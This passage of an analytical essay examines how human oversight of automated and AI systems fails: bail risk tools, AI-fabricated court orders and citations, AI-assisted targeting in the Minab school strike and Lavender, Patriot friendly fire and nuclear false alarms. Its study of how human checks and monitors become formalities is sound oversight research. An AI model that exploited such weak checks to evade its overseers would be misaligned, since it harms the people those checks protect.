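Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. They report that judges in the trial followed the tool 70% of the time, but that figure alone does not show how much the advice influenced them. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its advice and in 75.5% with it, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. In the Swedish ambulance trial, showing dispatchers the software's choice raised agreement by almost 27 points.

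The Dane County judge was particularly willing to reject harsh advice. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge could see this, the judge still chose release without a deposit in 162 of 335 cases, or 48%. Evidence from other places points the same way. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months. In New York City judges do not follow the recommendations and are not consistent across races either, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

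So the conclusion is right about the scores researchers have studied, but it should not reassure anyone about AI in courts generally. Nobody in Dane County planted wrong scores to test whether the judge would notice them. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined the judge's overrides and found that they were not necessarily correct. A judge can therefore be independent of a tool without being good at spotting its mistakes. The trial also covered only one county and a short printout that competed for the judge's attention with a police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments. It gives little guidance on how a judge would treat a polished ten-page draft received at the end of a long day.

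### Secret methods and trusted software

A defendant cannot contest a risk score without knowing how it is calculated. Eric Loomis raised this objection after a judge who had seen a COMPAS report rating him a high risk of reoffending sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and the judge had other grounds. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, that they must give independent reasons for the sentence, and that the report must carry written warnings about the tool's weaknesses.

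The requirement for independent reasons is the most valuable part of the ruling, because it gives an appeal court something to review. But nobody can tell whether the score had already determined the judge's decision before the judge wrote those reasons. Checking the inputs is also a poor substitute for checking the weights, because a defendant who can confirm that the report gives the right age still cannot argue that age counts for too much.

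A company's software can do wider harm than a judge's private prejudices, because a badly chosen weight affects every courtroom in the state. Defenders of the ruling can fairly reply that a judge's mind is no more open to inspection than the software, but keeping the software secret seems to gain courts very little. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a simple weighted sum, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that more complex models predict crime any better. A court could therefore insist on a published formula without losing much accuracy.

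The worst known case of courts trusting software involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. Fujitsu made it, and the British Post Office used it in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that the people who ran the branches make up the shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, including cases brought by other authorities. Some went to prison, and many lost their businesses and savings.

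English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The defendants had no such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. Many later said that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having problems, so they did not know there were other cases like theirs. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

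Those defendants all had a named judge and a right of appeal. The loop failed at detection, which took about 20 years because only the opposing side could see the fault. A right to challenge software therefore helps defendants little unless they can obtain its error records and show them to an independent expert. Access to these records and an expert is even more important with a trained model, which may contain no identifiable bug.

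### Court orders with invented contents

A language model can write the reasons for a decision, whereas a score only influences the decision. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had issued an opinion containing false quotations in a securities lawsuit. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of his chambers, which he had given only orally. An early draft then reached the public record without the usual review.

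Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that an appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that were not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate (2025) explained that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and that somebody had published it by mistake. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

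The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order the next day, but the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. He also removed the original from public view, though the court's record noted the replacement. He said he removed it so that nobody would cite a flawed order. The appeals judges were more critical and said they were lucky that the state had attached a copy of it to a later motion. Without that copy, they could not have examined the court's first order.

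On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled Wingate's later order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). As a result, people who had done nothing wrong lost the protection they had won, at least for now.

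At the hearing, a lawyer named McDuff defended Wingate by arguing that AI had not told the judge to grant the order, News From The States reports. This is a serious argument, since a judge can reach a sound decision and then sign a badly researched explanation of it. But the other side can only contest the explanation. If a program invented the facts in it, the losing party has to refute reasons that may never have been the judge's own, and a higher court cannot tell what the judge relied on. The appeals court also suspected more than carelessness. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes its finding that the judge, or perhaps "its AI agent", had manipulated the law "to satisfy a policy agenda". If that is right, part of the case was ordinary misuse of judicial power. The invented parties look more like passive loss of control, because the chambers nominally had several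 levels of review and the draft bypassed all of them.

Both judges have since tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on AI drafting in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has staff print each cited case and attach it. Printing helps catch cases that do not exist, but somebody still has to read the real ones to check that the draft describes them correctly. The federal courts' interim guidance is looser. It permits experiments with AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

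In both cases the litigants had capable lawyers who noticed the errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had demanded explanations from the two judges, said in a speech that the truth might never have come out if the litigant had been poor or had no lawyer (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). Nobody knows how many such orders have gone unnoticed. Dechert reports that an Oklahoma state judge has admitted that he used ChatGPT for research himself and issued an order citing two nonexistent cases.

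### Fabricated citations in filings

Most fabrications enter a court through the documents that lawyers and litigants file. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions in December 2025, around 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. For Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) separately counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

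Some of this growth may come from courts looking harder for fabrications, but the true number is almost certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) notes that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges do not always mention those they find, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

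Each entry in the database is an error that somebody caught, so in a sense it records control that worked. Fake citations are most dangerous when they pass every check. Courts rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes, but this can fail. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador called Kyra, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm failed to notice and copied them into its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026).

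Using AI to check AI can fail in a similar way. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found false quotations in a draft that the chatbot Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in the filing and fined the lawyer $1,000. Specialised legal search tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 in which the specialised tools still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

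Some errors take more work to catch than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can discover an invented case in a minute by searching for it, but must read a real judgment to discover that it does not support the claim.

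### Delay, drafting tools and China's courts

Courts have good reasons to want help with paperwork. The Crown Court in England and Wales had nearly 80,000 open cases in late 2025, and a defendant who is jailed for a year before trial and then acquitted has lost that year. Software can transcribe hearings, summarise long files and write up a judge's notes. Litigants who cannot afford a lawyer can use a chatbot to draft a motion they could not have written alone. These litigants are also the most exposed to the chatbot's mistakes, as people without lawyers account for 60% of the US cases in the analysis that Legal Reader describes.

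Drafting software threatens human control less if the judge reads the file and reaches a conclusion before seeing a draft, because the judge can then recognise a draft that misstates that conclusion. A judge who starts from a finished draft has to search for faults in an argument that already sounds complete, and may have no view of the case to compare it with.

China's courts routinely use such tools on a large scale. In 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen introduced a system built on a language model that assists judges at each stage from filing to the draft judgment. The Supreme People's Court had specified in 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide for them, that its output is for reference only, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. The EU's AI Act also leaves the final decision to people, and it classifies software that helps judges apply the law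 as high-risk.

The Chinese rule preserves an identifiable judge, but other software in the same courts can weaken that protection. Some courts use programs that compare a draft judgment with past decisions in similar cases and alert senior officials when it departs too far from them. These programs would catch the arbitrary differences between judges that researchers have found elsewhere, but a judge who departs from the pattern may have to justify this to a superior. A busy judge then has a reason to follow past decisions even after reading the file and forming a different view, and the defendant cannot tell from the signed judgment whether the judge did so.

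## Military targeting: when human approval stops being a check

Unlike a conviction, an air strike cannot be reversed, so armed forces have to catch their mistakes before they fire. Under the customary laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Iran has ratified adds that attackers in doubt about a school must presume it is civilian.

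A person can approve a strike without checking the target, just as a judge can sign a draft without reading it, so a recorded approval does not prove that anyone made a check. Yet armed forces that use AI to find targets usually answer criticism by pointing out that a person approves each strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports this position from Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East.

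### What makes an approval real

An approval is formal if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, but it is a real check only if that person would probably have rejected a wrong target.

For human approval to be a check, the approver needs evidence from outside the record that produced the recommendation. An officer who compares a proposed target with the database it came from will always find a match. The approver also needs time to look at the evidence and the competence to interpret it, which includes knowing what mistakes the software tends to make. Somebody trained to recognise missile launchers may not recognise a playground. Finally, the approver needs the power to refuse, and officers have little of it if they must justify every refusal to an impatient superior but never have to justify an approval.

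More time cannot make up for poor information. An extra hour does not help a reviewer who has only a ten-year-old photograph. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of whether human approval works as a check, because reviewers who reject nothing may have been given an accurate list. A better test would be to slip sites known to be civilian into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

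### From data to damage assessment

US targeting starts with data about places. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a government watchdog found in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

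Planners then draw up candidate targets. They select deliberate targets, such as a headquarters, in advance, while other targets move or appear only during the fighting. The main software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Maven supports human decisions, unlike weapons that select targets themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Maven can suggest targets and takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. So far, the military has mostly designed its AI to find unknown or moving targets.

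Maven also helps staff rank the candidate targets and match them with munitions and fuel. A high rank means that a target would be worth hitting if its record is correct, so the rank can't be used as evidence that the record is correct.

Military lawyers review the target list to check whether each target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. They rely on the information in the file. If the file identifies a school as a naval base building, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve it as a target.

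A commander then approves the strikes and, under US doctrine, is responsible for them. Doctrine allows but does not require the commander to order target vetting first, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable".

In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. According to Albergotti, this comparison usually happens only after a person has noticed an anomaly, so it is least likely when reviewers suspect nothing.

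After the strike, analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, as Cohen explains in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. This assessment is the feedback in the control loop, and without it the same kind of mistake can recur in the next day's strikes.

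### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in October, so most of the known details come from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times.

The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

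In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

The age of the planners' evidence is unclear. The New York Times reported that their imagery was seven years old and did not show a school, but the pitch and painted walls were already there by 2019. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, which would better explain why planners did not identify a school. If the seven-year figure is right, someone may have seen the school in the imagery and failed to recognise it.

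In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, which left staff little time to finalise the targets. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site when the strikes began. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's targeting platform had built-in alerts for information that needed re-checking, but that senior commanders set them aside to save time. If most of the records were old, the alerts probably appeared on many targets, which would have given commanders little reason to stop at one particular building.

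The Pentagon had also removed many of the people whose job was to raise objections. ProPublica reports that, the year before, officials had sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths. The wider civilian-protection mission lost around 90% of its roughly 200 staff. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the inquiry said that nobody from the civilian-protection team looked at the Minab site before the attack.

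Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff trusted Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Preparing a list of proposed targets could take hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven helped reduce much of this to minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Minab, school staff had begun phoning parents to collect their children early because bombs were falling on Tehran, and the missiles hit while some children were still waiting.

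The commanders had the authority to refuse this target, and if the alerts covered its record, they also had a reason to. They lacked recent information about the site and chose not to take the time to get it.

The feedback after the strike was also incomplete. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, although other commanders could have used them to avoid mistakes in ongoing strikes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. An independent inquiry may be a good way to establish blame, but the official's reply does not explain why officers who were still choosing targets could not learn from it.

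### What is in dispute

Nobody has a final death toll. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that doctors at the local hospital estimated on the first evening that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168. Some reports treat that figure as the total, while others treat it as the number of children and add 14 adults. Outsiders could not easily check because Iran restricted foreign journalists and shut down the internet.

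The US government has not directly accepted responsibility. Airwars notes that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. In July President Trump said old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have caused the attack, but he doubted that anybody could ever say what happened. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have.

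In September a fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers the Minab strike and one in Lamerd the same day, for which Centcom denies responsibility. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the missile was aimed at the school building and had not missed the base next door. Those who aimed it may still have mistaken the building for a naval facility. The mission's report is not binding, though courts could eventually use it. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes.

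People also disagree about whether AI was to blame. Former military officials told Albergotti in March that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists over many years, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, the school was already on a US target list. Software therefore didn't need to find it. Chennamkulath finds no evidence that AI chose the school. But Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes.

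Both accounts can be right. People made the original error, and other people later failed to look for it, partly because they thought the software was checking for it. NDTV's headline about an AI "kill chain" suggests more than the evidence supports. But Maven may still have weakened the human check even if it did not choose the school. Bloomberg's account is the better evidence on that question because it draws on people involved in the inquiry and on more than two dozen current and former officials, while Albergotti's sources spoke before investigators had submitted their findings.

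### How long a thousand checks take

Suppose that a reviewer needs 30 minutes per target to find a recent satellite image, compare it with the old one and look the address up on a public map. For 1,000 targets,

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours, and 500 ÷ 24 ≈ 21

so about 21 reviewers would have to work for a full day without a pause. In eight-hour shifts, the same work would take 63 people. At one minute per target, a single person could get through the whole list in under 17 hours, but a minute is barely enough to read the entry and click.

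The check was easier than these figures suggest. The United States had compiled its Iranian target list over decades, and fixed sites such as naval bases could be checked in advance. Seven reviewers working ordinary days could have finished 500 hours of checks in two weeks. The lack of time to check fixed sites therefore resulted largely from decisions about staffing and when to start.

Thirty minutes is probably too little to update a target's whole file. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence set out to update several thousand old records with new imagery and other intelligence, and the most important ones took more than a year, the Los Angeles Times reports. But the reviewer in this example only has to notice that a building has a football pitch and stop the strike until somebody finds out more.

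### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Minab involved a wrong record of a building, while the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, is about identifying people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

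The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after it checked a sample by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been listed wrongly. The number of people on the list depended on the decision threshold.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure that the person was a man. At that speed, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Checking for a man's voice uses information from outside the score, but it catches only one kind of mistake and would not protect a male civil defence worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's.

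The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces were free to attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The officers and the army contradict each other about what Lavender was. Their accounts of the human check conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers finish one in 20 seconds. The officers' account is specific and several of them support it, but readers cannot check it against records. The army's reply mostly describes rules, so it leaves open how closely people followed them under pressure. The army's logs could settle much of this if they record how long each review lasted, what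 evidence the officer opened and how often the officer refused approval.

Judges in the Dane County bail trial often rejected the tool's harsh advice, so people do not always follow a score. But those judges had a defendant in front of them and a lawyer arguing the defendant's side, while a person on a target list has nobody to speak for them.

### When everyone relies on somebody else's check

After Minab, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but added that users can come to expect more from a system than the contract provides for, The Free Press Journal reports.

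This creates an accountability gap. The supplier relies on the military to provide accurate data. An analyst who records a doubt relies on somebody else to act on it. Targeting staff rely on the software to detect old records, and the commander relies on the staff to have removed bad targets. Each can reasonably explain their own part, but nobody has confirmed that the building is still a naval base.

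Several approval steps can make targeting look safer than it is. If three independent checks each catch 80% of wrong targets, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the planner, the lawyer and the commander all consult the same outdated record, the second and third checks add almost nothing, even if everyone acts in good faith.

A military lawyer could object that no such gap exists. US doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike, whatever software their staff used. International law also holds commanders criminally responsible if they order war crimes, or if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Spreading responsibility to suppliers and programmers might weaken commanders' accountability by giving them somebody else to blame.

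The objection is right that somebody must answer for each strike, and armies should keep that rule. But a criminal court would generally need proof that a commander acted knowingly or at least recklessly, and when a strike results from a series of small omissions, it may be that nobody did. The alerts therefore matter, because a commander who overrode a warning has a much weaker defence than one who never saw it. A state can owe reparations even if no individual is guilty, and the UN mission called on the United States to pay them in full.

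Assigning responsibility also depends on evidence that the military holds. In July, about two dozen senators demanded the inquiry's findings and a concrete plan to prevent a repeat, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. Command responsibility, which identifies who should answer after a strike, does not ensure that anyone makes the check beforehand.

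### Whether AI could protect civilians

Minab is also a good argument for using more AI. People reviewed the building repeatedly over several years and left the record wrong, although the school operated openly and appeared in Iranian business listings. Software could check every entry on a target list against public maps and recent images each night, without fatigue or reliance on earlier reviews. Manual updates have not kept up. In the mid-2010s, some US records for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to update them by hand.

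Software could also make human review more practical. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets as doubtful, reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of those 50 and finish in 25 hours, whereas reviewing all 1,000 that way would take 500. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. The law may eventually require such tools, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a commander would struggle to argue that an automated search taking seconds was not feasible.

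This argument is convincing for fixed sites, provided the software draws on information from outside the targeting database. A language model that summarises an outdated file will produce a summary that reads well but is also outdated. People would also have to keep checking a sample of the targets the software passes, or they would never learn what it misses.

The harder problem is that a more accurate process can still hit more wrong targets if it strikes more often. Suppose a slow process strikes 100 targets and gets 2% of them wrong, while a faster one strikes 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong. The faster process has a quarter of the error rate but hits five wrong targets instead of two. Supporters can answer that a government determined to strike 1,000 targets would do so anyway, with worse information. That may be true for Iran, since the president's administration, not the software, ordered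 a massive assault. But Albergotti reports that new technology allows far more and faster strikes than in earlier conflicts. A government is more likely to order a thousand strikes in a day if its staff can prepare them. Whether AI spares civilians therefore depends heavily on whether commanders use the hours it saves to check targets or to add more of them.

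## Weapons and nuclear command: losing the time to intervene

The commanders who approved the Minab strike could have taken longer to check the target. A crew defending against missiles often does not have that time, because a missile may land within minutes. Some defensive weapons therefore have an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless a person stops it. The ability to stop it is of little use without enough time to decide. If a crew needs 90 seconds to work out that a radar track is a friendly aircraft and the computer fires after 60, a working override button will not save the aircrew.

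Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes older kinds, including torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War and ship-mounted guns that dozens of countries have used for years against incoming missiles.

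### The Patriot errors of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In 2003 its computer followed programmed rules and did not learn from data, but its crews had the same difficulty as people who supervise modern AI. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch. The Army took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

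Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men on board.

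The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Another minute would have helped mainly because the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

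Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby, but they left the computers in automatic mode. Later in the war, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

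An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. To abort it in time, the officer would have had to realise within moments that an order to prepare had caused a launch and that the track was false. The new safeguard had also made the system harder to understand, because "ready" now meant "fire" whenever the computer was in automatic mode.

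These errors were rare compared with the number of flights, but they made up a large share of the cases where Patriot fired. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But it faced only nine enemy missiles in the areas it was defending, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, killed friendly aircrew.

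Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, Patriot's maker, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Hawley explains why this override failed in practice. Operators had to stay alert through what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at this kind of monitoring and slow to regain their grasp of a situation that a computer has been handling. Hawley warned the Army about these problems in 1992. But the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army overconfident in the system, and it cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

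### A drone boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The drone's engine started, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first report of the accident, quotes a Navy spokesperson saying the drone had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

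Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, adds an account from one person with direct knowledge, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The same kinds of fault contributed to a second accident weeks later, in which a drone boat hit a stalled one and vaulted over its deck.

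Nobody has shown that the drone boat acted against its operators' commands, but the accident illustrates how little time people may have to intervene. If the tow line was 30 metres long and the drone closed the gap at 5 metres per second, the captain had six seconds. An engineer ashore with a working stop button would have had to notice the movement, understand it and send the command within that time. Physically preventing the engine from starting under tow would have protected the captain without anybody having to react.

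### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. AI could classify satellite and radar signals for early warning, help intelligence staff track an opponent's missiles and submarines, and help planners match weapons to targets and prepare options for a leader. Advisers could also ask a language model how the other side is likely to respond.

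Maas and colleagues consider AI in or around nuclear weapons a greater catastrophic danger than autonomous weapons alone. They think autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because of limits on production and cost.

Few people propose letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after a mistake, and there have been no nuclear attacks between nuclear powers to train a system on. Leaders also have an interest in keeping this power for themselves. However, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. An opponent would have less hope that the leader would back down, but the leader would also be less able to stop a launch after a false alarm.

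AI can influence a decision even when a human makes it. A president with ten minutes to decide would rely on a short summary and list of options. If software described a doubtful radar track as confirmed, or left "wait for more evidence" off the list, the president's approval could be a formality.

### The Petrov case and the base rate

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union in 1983. *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, says the country was on alert for retaliation after its forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning system called Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile. It soon indicated four more.

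The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had to find the mistake themselves, with less time and during a very tense month. People who say he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war probably overstate his role, since he could not launch anything and Soviet leaders would have had other sources of information. Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had evidence from outside the alarm and training that left room for doubt.

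His doubt was also justified by arithmetic. Suppose that 1 check in 10,000 coincides with a real attack, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. In 10 million checks there are 1,000 attacks. The system detects 990 of them, but it also gives 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

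False alarms far outnumber real ones because the 0.1% applies to vastly more checks than the 99% does. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others.

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| It gives false alarms on 0.01% of checks | 50% |
| A second, fully independent system with the same error rates also gives an alarm | 99% |
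| 1 check in a million coincides with an attack | 0.1% |

The assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack at each check is far too high. At one check a minute, it would mean about one nuclear attack a week. With a realistic figure, a single alarm from even a very good system would almost certainly be false.

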